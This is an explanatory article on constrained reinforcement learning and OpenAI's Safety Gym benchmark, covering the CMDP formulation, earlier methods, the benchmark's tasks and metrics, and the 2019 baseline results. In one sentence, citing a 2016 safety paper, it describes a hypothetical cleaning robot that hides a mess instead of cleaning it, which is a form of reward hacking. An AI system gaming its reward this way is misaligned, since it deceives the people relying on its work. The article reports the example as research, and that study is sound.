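# Safety Gym and the growth of constrained reinforcement learning

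## Constrained reinforcement learning before 2019

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Constrained RL adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions, and accepts only behaviour that keeps the cost within a limit. In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained RL. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained RL as the standard framework for safe exploration, which means avoiding harmful actions both during and after learning. The mathematics of constrained RL had already been in a textbook since 1999, and several research communities had worked on versions of the problem, each with its own notion of safety and its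 own test tasks.

### Learning by trial and error

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. For a robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the distance to nearby objects, and an action might be a force on each motor. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

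Reinforcement learning suits problems where judging behaviour is easier than working out the best behaviour in advance. For example, a reward for forward speed can teach a robot to walk without anyone programming its knees. But the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and the usual ways of choosing them, such as occasionally picking one at random, ignore danger. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the worst result of a bad guess in an Atari video game is a lower score, while a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Punishing the crash does not help at first. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) observed in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent that learns from punishment has to break a rule many times before its policy changes.

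Most of the famous results in RL up to 2019, including those in Go and StarCraft, came from simulators or games, where mistakes do no harm. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, because they thought good simulators would be hard to build for such tasks. Their case for making safe exploration a central topic of RL research relied heavily on this forecast.

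### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. ("Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.) A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem is

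$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where, in the version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the sequences of states and actions that the policy can produce, which may vary because the policy, the environment or both are random. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later steps count for less. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest average reward. If there are several costs, a feasible policy must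 meet every limit.

Many tasks have episodes of fixed length and no discounting. In that case $J_c$ is the average total cost per episode, and $d$ has the same unit, for instance collisions per episode. Discounting makes these values harder to interpret, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 100 counts as only about 0.37 of a collision.

The inequality can also limit quantities other than the average total cost. Ray and colleagues list several variants from earlier work, including limits on the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold, on the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes, and on the cost in each state separately. A limit on the average is weaker than a hard constraint, which must hold at every step or in every episode.

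### Why a limit and not a penalty

An alternative is to keep ordinary RL and subtract points for unsafe events, but this has a problem, which an example with invented numbers shows. A warehouse robot can drive in one of three styles, and its owner tolerates two light collisions per shift. Each delivery earns one point, and the designer subtracts a fixed penalty for each collision.

| Driving style | Deliveries per shift | Collisions per shift | Score with penalty 2 | Score with penalty 3 | Score with penalty 5 |
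|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2, fast driving scores best and the robot collides ten times a shift. With a penalty of 5, any driving loses points, so the best policy is to stay parked. Careful driving scores best only if the penalty is between 2.75 and 4. The designer needs the figures in the table to work out that range, and nobody has them before training. The range also changes with the reward. If the owner starts to award two points per delivery, it becomes 5.5 to 8, and the penalty of 3 that worked before now leads to fast driving.

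A CMDP with collisions as the cost and $d = 2$ doesn't require that guess. Fast driving is infeasible, and careful driving delivers more than the other remaining style. Doubling the points per delivery doesn't change this result. The owner still has to choose a limit, but it is a number of collisions, which is what the owner cares about. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot could also meet it by driving fast on one shift in five and staying parked on the other four. Careful driving beats this only because it averages eight deliveries per shift instead of six.

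The choice of penalty weight also mattered in experiments. In Achiam and colleagues' Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, reported a similar split. To protect the motors of six simulated robots, they tried to keep average torque, the twisting force at the joints, below 25%. With no penalty on torque, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, used 37.8% and earned a reward of about 2,990. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it used 13.9% and earned a reward near zero. Their own method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, used 26.7%, slightly over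 the limit, and earned a reward of 1,547.

The comparison favors the adaptive method more than it appears to, because the fixed penalties that Tessler and colleagues tried jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a finer search might have found a workable value in between. On another robot, Walker2d, training with no penalty stayed under 25% and earned more than five times the reward of the adaptive method, an exception that they acknowledge. Good fixed penalties do sometimes exist, but finding one can take many training runs.

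Ray and colleagues argued for constraints mainly because no procedure converts a desired level of safety into a penalty weight that a designer could check before training. They added that a fixed weight does not keep the agent safe during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. A cost limit does not make training safe by itself either. They concede that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not specify how an agent can stay among them while it learns, or how to measure whether it did.

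### Operations research, control and risk

The theory of CMDPs belongs to operations research, the mathematics of running complicated systems efficiently. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimizes one cost while keeping the others below set limits. Many of the applications came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* includes the example of choosing another route when the direct one is unavailable. The "costs" in such work are mostly waiting times and lost messages rather than injuries.

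Altman's 1999 book covered two methods that later researchers repeatedly returned to. The first is linear programming, in which the unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a standard calculation finds the best feasible policy exactly. The second is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from reward.

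Even so, RL researchers made little use of CMDPs for a long time. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) wrote that CMDPs "have not been very popular in RL" and attributed this to problems with the existing solution methods. Linear programming needs a known model of the environment and a manageable list of states. A 25-by-25 grid with four possible moves gives 2,500 frequencies to solve for, which is easy. But the state of the simulated humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments consists of 102 continuous quantities, so its possible states can't be listed. The Lagrangian method scales better, but Chow and colleagues considered it numerically unstable, and its policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only after training has converged.

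Control engineers had been keeping machines within safe bounds for much longer. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) write that safe control has a long history, while research on safe RL is still in its early stages. The branches of safe control they name include predictive, adaptive and robust control. Predictive control uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. Adaptive control corrects its model as data come in, and robust control prepares for the worst case within a stated range of errors.

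Lyapunov functions also come from control theory. They assign to each state a quantity resembling energy, and if that quantity never rises, the system stays within bounds. Tools like these often let engineers prove that a system is safe, but they require knowledge of the system. Dalal and colleagues objected that one control-theoretic method from 2017 guaranteed safe exploration only for someone who already knew a good deal about the particular machine.

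Within RL, one line of work changed what the agent maximizes. Ordinary RL maximizes average reward, so a steady reward and a gamble with the same mean count as equally good. Risk-sensitive RL subtracts a measure of risk, such as the variance of the reward, or optimizes for the worst case. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) count papers by Heger (1994), Borkar (2001), Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) among its foundations. This work overlapped with constrained RL, since Chow and colleagues cite Geibel and Wysotzki's paper as a source for the Lagrangian treatment of CMDPs. However, a robot that does well under these measures may earn steady reward while regularly hitting people. Ray and colleagues later rejected risk measures on reward as a basis for safety because they mix up how well the agent does its job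 with how much harm it does.

By 2015 there was enough of this work for Javier García and Fernando Fernández to publish a long survey in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to Gu and colleagues, the survey sorted methods into two groups. One group changes the criterion that the agent optimizes, and constraints were just one option there, alongside worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria. The other group changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

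### Safe exploration as an AI safety problem

Safe exploration gained a new audience in 2016 through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, so the paper proposed five problems on which researchers could run experiments immediately. It illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time (side effects), hide a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking), need more human checking than anyone can provide (scalable oversight), or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift). The fifth problem was safe exploration. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

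"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of its five problems. Engineers at the time could often write a rule against each known catastrophe, such as a manoeuvre that takes over whenever a robot helicopter gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. The paper argued that the list would be too long for an agent that runs a power grid. It reviewed several remedies, including learning from demonstrations, practice in simulation, human oversight and bounded exploration, and mentioned constraints only briefly, under the last of these.

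They also asked for a test suite containing conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, with enough of a pattern that a clever agent could foresee the danger. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did some of this, but an agent might learn only the quirks of one such task.

The following year, a group at DeepMind built a first suite of test environments, presented in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells that illustrates one of eight safety problems. It has a reward function that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. The paper calls a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, meaning that the stated objective fails to capture what people want, and a robustness problem if they are the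 same.

DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" classed safe exploration as a robustness problem and tested it in one environment, island navigation. The agent has to cross an island to a goal, and entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At each step it also receives its distance from the nearest water, which should stay above zero even during learning. DeepMind's researchers trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal but entered the water more than 100 times while learning. The distance signal had no effect because neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it.

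This would have counted as a success if only the finished policy had been scored. Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems deserved higher priority than robustness problems, because an agent earns more reward by overcoming a robustness problem but has no incentive to repair a faulty reward. That argument holds for the end of training but does not address harm done during it. If the algorithms had been training a physical robot, both would have corrected their behavior only after a hundred wrecks. The researchers knew of little work that combined safe exploration with deep RL, and they suggested three-dimensional worlds with physics as a next step.

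### Deep RL with constraints, 2017 to 2019

Work on constrained reinforcement learning was at an early stage in 2017, when Achiam and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI published Constrained Policy Optimization. The algorithm aims to keep the policy within or close to the cost limit at every update, not only at the end of training. They tested it on two tasks, using a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid as agents. In Circle, the agent runs around a wide circle without leaving a safe region. In Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs.

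Dalal and colleagues started from the problem of cooling data centres, where temperature and pressure must stay below a threshold at all times. Their method adds a final layer to the policy network that changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the next state within bounds. They tested it on tasks they built, in which a ball follows a moving target inside a box or a spaceship flies to a target between walls. Touching the boundary ends the episode. For comparison, they tried penalties near the boundary, with six different widths for the penalized margin. No width prevented the violations, and the best width varied between tasks without any clear trend. With the added layer, there were no violations in any run. This result excludes 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which they used beforehand to train the layer's model and which could also end in a violation.

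Chow and colleagues used the Lyapunov function from control theory to turn one limit on total cost into a separate condition for each state. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, motivated by the DeepMind gridworlds. Each step on an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the limit was 1 or 5 per episode. Once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe, while the Lagrangian method tended to exceed the limit during training. A follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), combined the idea with standard deep RL algorithms to handle continuous actions such as motor forces. Besides the six robots with torque limits, Tessler and colleagues used a small Mars rover grid in which the shorter path ran past more rocks and the limit applied to the probability of a crash.

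| Work | Test tasks | What the limit applies to | How the results show safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Circle and Gather, with three simulated bodies | Average discounted sum of costs | Curves of average cost during training |
| Dalal and colleagues | Ball and Spaceship, two versions each | Every state | Number of test episodes that ended in a violation |
| Chow and colleagues | Grid with obstacles | Average total cost per episode | Curves of average cost during training |
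| Tessler and colleagues | Mars rover grid; six robots with torque limits | Probability of a crash; average torque | Learning curves and final values |

Ray and colleagues complained in 2019 that such differences in tasks and procedures made methods hard to compare. They had an interest in saying so, since they were introducing a benchmark and one of them had written the 2017 algorithm, but the earlier papers support the complaint. Dalal and colleagues judged Constrained Policy Optimization unsuitable for their purposes because it keeps costs within limits on average and they needed safety in every state. Tessler and colleagues did not compare their method with Constrained Policy Optimization or with Dalal and colleagues' method, because the constraints were of different kinds. Chow and colleagues left a comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization to future work. Each of these decisions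 was reasonable, but together they meant that the new methods were rarely tested on the same task.

The measures differed too. If an agent crashed constantly in the first tenth of training and never again, a table of final values would show a perfect record, a learning curve would show an early spike, and a running count would show hundreds of crashes. Even curves labelled "cost" could show different quantities. For most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues plotted a deliberately tightened cost because that was what their algorithm controlled. This cost added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time to the cost of every step, safe or unsafe. In mid-2019, readers could not have worked out from the published numbers which of these methods kept an agent safest while it learned.

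## How Safety Gym works and what its first tests found

Safety Gym gave researchers a common set of tasks and a common way to count unsafe events during and after training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the 21 November release post, argued that progress on safe exploration had to begin with deciding what to measure. The package contains a tool for building simulated worlds and a fixed suite of 27 environments. Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on the suite. Constrained Policy Optimization, which a member of the team had introduced two years earlier, exceeded the limit on unsafe events in almost every environment, while the older Lagrangian approach mostly stayed within it.

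### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Every environment has one robot on a flat floor among scattered objects, and the physics simulator MuJoCo computes how everything moves. The simplest robot, Point, moves in two dimensions, with one motor for turning and one for going forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so even driving straight requires both motors to work together. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, two at the hip and one at the knee. Its body is stable enough that it stays upright and travels some distance when it moves at random, but it still has to learn to walk.

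In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a marked circle, after which a new circle appears elsewhere. In Button, it has to press whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push, it has to move a box into a marked area. Each task has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add unsafe objects. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1.

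| Unsafe element | How it behaves | Where it incurs a cost in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive across | All 18 constrained environments |
| Vase | A small block that moves when the robot hits it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | A rigid obstacle that stays where it is | Push, level 2 |
| Wrong button | A button other than the highlighted one | Button, levels 1 and 2 |
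| Gremlin | A block that keeps moving | Button, levels 1 and 2 |

These elements are difficult in different ways. A pillar blocks the robot's path, but nothing physical keeps the robot out of a hazard. A gremlin may have moved by the time the robot arrives. A button that is wrong now may be right a moment later, so the agent can't simply learn to avoid certain objects.

Level 2 is more crowded than level 1, although its hazards are more spread out. According to the *Goal* page in the documentation for Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark's successor, level 1 has 8 hazards in a square 3 units wide, and level 2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases in a square 4 units wide. That makes 0.89 hazards per square unit at level 1 and 0.63 at level 2. Counting the vases, level 2 has 1.25 objects per square unit that the robot must avoid.

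The layout changes at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues worried that agents could do well on earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, with little or no ability to generalize. In the 2017 Circle task, for example, the safe region had the same boundaries every time. A Safety Gym agent has to learn to avoid hazards wherever they are, because a memorized route won't work in the next episode.

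### One episode of PointGoal1

At the start of an episode, the program places the robot, the goal, eight hazards and one vase at random and discards any arrangement in which objects are too close together. The code in *engine.py*, which builds the environments, also checks that the robot starts in a safe position.

The agent then receives its first observation, a list of 60 numbers. Twelve come from the robot's own sensors, which measure acceleration, speed, rotation and the direction of a magnetic field. The other 48 come from three simulated lidars, one for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases. A real lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, but Safety Gym by default calculates the readings from the objects' positions. Each lidar divides the surroundings into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees. A reading is 0 if no object of that kind lies within 3 units in that sector,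 and it rises towards 1 as the nearest one gets closer. A vase can't hide a hazard, because the program handles each kind of object separately.

According to OpenAI's instructions for the package, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page, the program also adds a weak signal to the sectors on either side of an object's own. This smooths the readings when the object crosses into the next sector, where otherwise one would drop and another jump. It also gives some indication of where in its sector the object is.

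The agent answers with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for each motor. The simulator moves the robot and returns a new observation, a reward and, separately, a cost. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = D_{t-1} - D_t \;(+\,1 \text{ if the robot has reached the goal}),$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$. If the goal is 1.5 units away and its circle has a radius of 0.3, the robot earns 1.2 for the approach and 1 for arriving, 2.2 in total. The route makes no difference to this sum, since whatever the robot loses by moving away it regains by coming back. But an episode lasts only 1,000 steps, so a robot that drives around hazards reaches fewer goals. Avoiding hazards therefore lowers the reward even though the reward formula does not mention them. The total can also be negative, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes, if the robot moves far enough from the goal.

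The cost is 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. Entering a hazard does not slow the robot, damage it or end the episode. Twenty steps in one hazard add the same cost as twenty one-step visits, so crossing a hazard quickly adds less cost than crossing it slowly. The single vase adds no cost at this level.

Suppose a robot reaches ten goals in an episode, gets 1.2 units closer each time and spends 40 steps in hazards. Its return, the total reward for the episode, is 22, and its episode cost is 40. An ordinary RL algorithm maximizes only the return. A constrained algorithm with a cost limit of 25 has to find a policy that spends fewer steps in hazards, which probably means reaching one or two fewer goals.

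### Three measurements and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues recommend tracking three quantities throughout training. The first two are the average return, $J_r$, and the average episode cost, $J_c$, both without discounting. They combine all kinds of unsafe event into one cost, so a step counts as 1 whether the robot touched a gremlin, entered a hazard or did both. The third quantity is the cost rate:

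$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost since training began}}{\text{number of steps since training began}}.$$

Episode cost describes the current policy, while the cost rate also includes everything the agent did while learning.

They call the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They rejected counting only the cost above the limit because the same number of unsafe events normally means the same amount of harm, whether or not a limit permitted them. Another alternative, total cost, makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. They acknowledge two weaknesses in the cost rate. When runs differ greatly in length, a long one can dilute a dangerous beginning. The rate also can't distinguish a steady policy from one that swings between very safe and very unsafe episodes.

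Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, any agent whose final policy meets the cost limit ranks above any agent whose final policy breaks it. If two agents both meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule does not rank them.

The rule's first step uses only results from the end of training, which can produce odd rankings. With a limit of 25, an agent that averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode during training and finished at 24 ranks above one that stayed at 26 throughout, although the first took almost four times as many unsafe steps. A robot that never moves also meets the limit in PointGoal1, so it outranks a robot that collects many goals but averages 26 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues present the rule as a guide for their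 own discussion and accept that other comparisons may suit other situations.

### Normalized scores

Returns and costs differ from one environment to another, so averaging the raw numbers would give some environments far more weight than others. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by that of a reference algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard deep RL method that ignores costs. For an environment $E$, the three scores are

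$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar \rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E},$$

where the quantities marked $E$ come from PPO at the end of its training there, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. PPO itself scores 1 on all three. The middle score, the normalized violation, compares how far two policies exceed the limit, and it is 0 for any policy that stays within it.

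Suppose, using invented numbers, that PPO earns a return of 20 at an episode cost of 125, a constrained agent earns 4 at a cost of 35, and the cost limit is 25. The constrained agent's normalized return is 4 / 20 = 0.20. PPO exceeds the limit by 100 and the constrained agent by 10, so the normalized violation is 10 / 100 = 0.10. Normalized returns this low occur in practice. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) ran several algorithms on 12 of the environments and divided the returns by those of their own PPO runs. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable cost penalty to PPO, scored 0.20 in PointGoal2.

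Return scores can exceed 1. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), another standard algorithm that ignores costs, averaged 1.436 in the Point environments in 2019. Violation scores also depend on how far PPO exceeds the limit. An agent that exceeds the limit by 30 scores 0.75 if PPO exceeds it by 40. An agent twice as far over the limit, at 60, scores only 0.40 if PPO exceeds it by 150.

Running the full set of constrained environments, SG18, takes a lot of computing power. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, so one run in each environment takes 720 million steps in total, 600 million of them in the six Doggo environments. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend SG6, which consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. One run in each of these takes 150 million steps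 in total.

### How many unsafe steps the limit allows

All the constrained algorithms in the 2019 tests had a cost limit of $d = 25$ per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a policy exactly at the limit spends 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues use the same figure, a cost rate of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025, as the target for training as a whole.

The target sounds strict, but training runs are long:

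$$10{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 0.025 = 250{,}000 \text{ unsafe steps}.$$

That allowance is for one Point or Car agent in one environment. A Doggo agent may take 2.5 million unsafe steps, and one run in each of the 18 environments may include 18 million in total. The Point and Car agents updated their policies every 30,000 steps, so they could take 750 unsafe steps between updates and still meet the target.

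The unsafe steps need not be spread evenly. A run of ten million steps has 10,000 episodes. If an agent averages 105 unsafe steps in the first 2,000 episodes and 5 in the remaining 8,000, the total is 210,000 + 40,000 = 250,000, which meets the target, and the final policy is well within the limit. The limit on the final policy is also an average, so a policy meets it exactly if it spends every step of one episode in a hazard and then has 39 episodes with no steps in a hazard.

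A quarter of a million unsafe steps can represent fewer accidents, since one slow drive across a hazard can take many steps. But if each unsafe step stood for contact with a person, anything close to this number would be unacceptable. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare how much simulated harm algorithms cause during training, but meeting its target does not make an algorithm safe enough to train on a real robot.

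These experiments used a limit of 25, but Safety Gym itself provides costs and lets the user choose the limit, which could be zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero would mean no costs in practically every episode. Later researchers mostly kept the original number. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 25 as the native cost limit of the successor benchmark. How strict that limit is depends on the length of an episode. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Goal environments with episodes of 500 steps, in which a limit of 25 would allow a policy to be unsafe 5% of the time.

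### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, which ignored costs, and three constrained algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and the weight rises while the agent's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new weight for each update. The researchers ran every algorithm in each environment with three different random seeds, for a total of 270 training runs. They tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that the results did not show each type of algorithm at its best.

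The averages over all 18 constrained environments at the end of training were:

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, but their returns were between two thirds and three quarters lower than PPO's. CPO achieved most of PPO's return, but its violation was still more than half as large as PPO's. Both Lagrangian methods therefore rank above CPO under the ranking rule, although CPO's return was more than twice as high as either of theirs.

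The rule doesn't rank either Lagrangian method above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the smaller SG6 set, the rule ranks TRPO-Lagrangian higher because it had both a higher return (0.565 against 0.38) and a lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323). But the cost rates are averages of three runs per environment, and a difference of 0.001 between them is too small to mean anything.

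The averages also conceal large differences between the robots:

| Algorithm | Point: return / violation | Car: return / violation | Doggo: return / violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward. Their violation scores were low because a robot that hardly moves rarely enters a hazard. CPO learned to earn reward with Doggo, but it exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which was not trying to meet it. Without Doggo, CPO's average violation would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.593, still far from zero.

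The difficulty lay in learning to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time, which Ray and colleagues left as an open problem. Each was manageable alone, since PPO and TRPO both learned to walk, and the Lagrangian methods earned a fair return with Point while nearly meeting the cost limit. One plausible explanation is that a robot that can barely walk stumbles into hazards long before it reaches many goals. The weight on cost then rises while the robot earns little reward, and standing still becomes the best policy available.

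Returns also fell in more crowded environments. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's normalized return dropped from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153. CPO's violation score fell from 0.757 to 0.428, but this doesn't show that CPO kept closer to the cost limit, because PPO's costs were much higher at level 2 and the same excess over the limit therefore produced a lower score.

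### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

The poor result for CPO was a surprise. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues had compared it with a Lagrangian method that they called primal-dual optimization. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and kept it there. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but overshot or undershot along the way, with a large spike when the simulated ant learned to run. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the new tests had overturned that result. Achiam, the first author of the 2017 paper, was also a co-author of the benchmark, so any bias he had should have favoured CPO.

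Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for CPO's violations, and inferred that Safety Gym's environments were harder than those in which researchers had previously tested it. At each update, CPO predicts how small changes to the policy will affect reward and cost, then picks the change that should earn the most reward without exceeding the cost limit. If the prediction is wrong, the new policy can still exceed the limit. The Lagrangian methods also use imperfect estimates, but they carry their weight on cost over from one update to the next. If the agent keeps exceeding the limit, that weight keeps rising, even if the predictions are wrong. CPO carries over no such weight, so a persistent error in its predictions can cause the same violation repeatedly.

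The two sets of experiments also differed in ways that probably hurt CPO:

| | 2017 tests | 2019 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 15 to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Episodes behind each update | About 50 to 3,300 | 30 for Point and Car, 60 for Doggo |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10, with discounting | 25, without discounting |
| Extra cost for predicted danger | In every task but one | None |

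An estimate of average cost from only 30 episodes is noisy. If the cost of single episodes typically varies by 40 around the average, the estimate will typically be off by about 7, which is large compared with a limit of 25. CPO uses each estimate to determine how much cost the next policy may incur. A Lagrangian method changes its weight gradually, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many updates.

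The extra cost in the last row tightened the constraint in most of the 2017 tasks, and Achiam and colleagues found that this safety margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Ray and colleagues left it out, so the 2019 tests examined a weaker version of the algorithm. The missing margin can't be the whole explanation, because CPO had nearly met the limit without it in 2017. The 2019 tests did not isolate any of these differences, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

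Two years later, Sikchi and colleagues partly repeated the tests, with mixed results. They trained agents for 20 million steps on the Goal and Push tasks and measured the share of policies during training that exceeded the cost limit. That share ranged from 0% with Doggo to 89% in CarGoal1 for CPO, and from 34% to 90% for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's share was higher than CPO's in 8 of the 12 environments. David Held, another author of the 2017 paper, worked on the 2021 experiment with PointGoal2.

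This does not restore the 2017 result, because the measure treats exceeding the limit by 1 the same as exceeding it by 100. A method that holds its cost at the limit will drift slightly above it about half the time, and PPO-Lagrangian's share was between 45% and 61% in 9 of the 12 environments. The 2019 scores measured how far the final policies exceeded the limit, and the Lagrangian methods did much better on that measure. The two findings can both be true, and a user who cannot tolerate any excess would care more about the second experiment.

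Sikchi and colleagues' repeat confirmed that constrained methods earned very little with Doggo. None of the five they tested got more than 8% of PPO's return in any Doggo environment. CPO never exceeded the limit and earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return, whereas OpenAI's version in 2019 had earned about half of PPO's return with a larger violation. The repeat's runs were a fifth as long, but the reversal suggests that CPO's score depends as much on the implementation and settings as on the algorithm.

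Ray and colleagues did not expect tuning alone to bring large and consistent gains. The algorithms they tested learn only from recent experience, so they must keep having unsafe experiences to know what to avoid. Ray and colleagues thought algorithms with a memory or a learned model of the environment were more promising. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) later supported that view with an agent that practises in a learned simulation of its surroundings. The agent met the cost limit in all six SG6 environments, including DoggoGoal1, using 64-by-64-pixel camera images instead of lidar readings.

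## How algorithms for constrained learning work and improved

Each algorithm in the 2019 tests repeatedly ran its current policy for a few dozen episodes to estimate the policy's reward and cost, then changed the policy. The constrained algorithms differed in how they weighed cost against reward when making the change. Some later researchers worked on that calculation, while others gave the policy more information or replaced much of the agent's experience with simulated experience.

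### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts an adjustable weight on cost, λ, which mathematicians call the Lagrange multiplier. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

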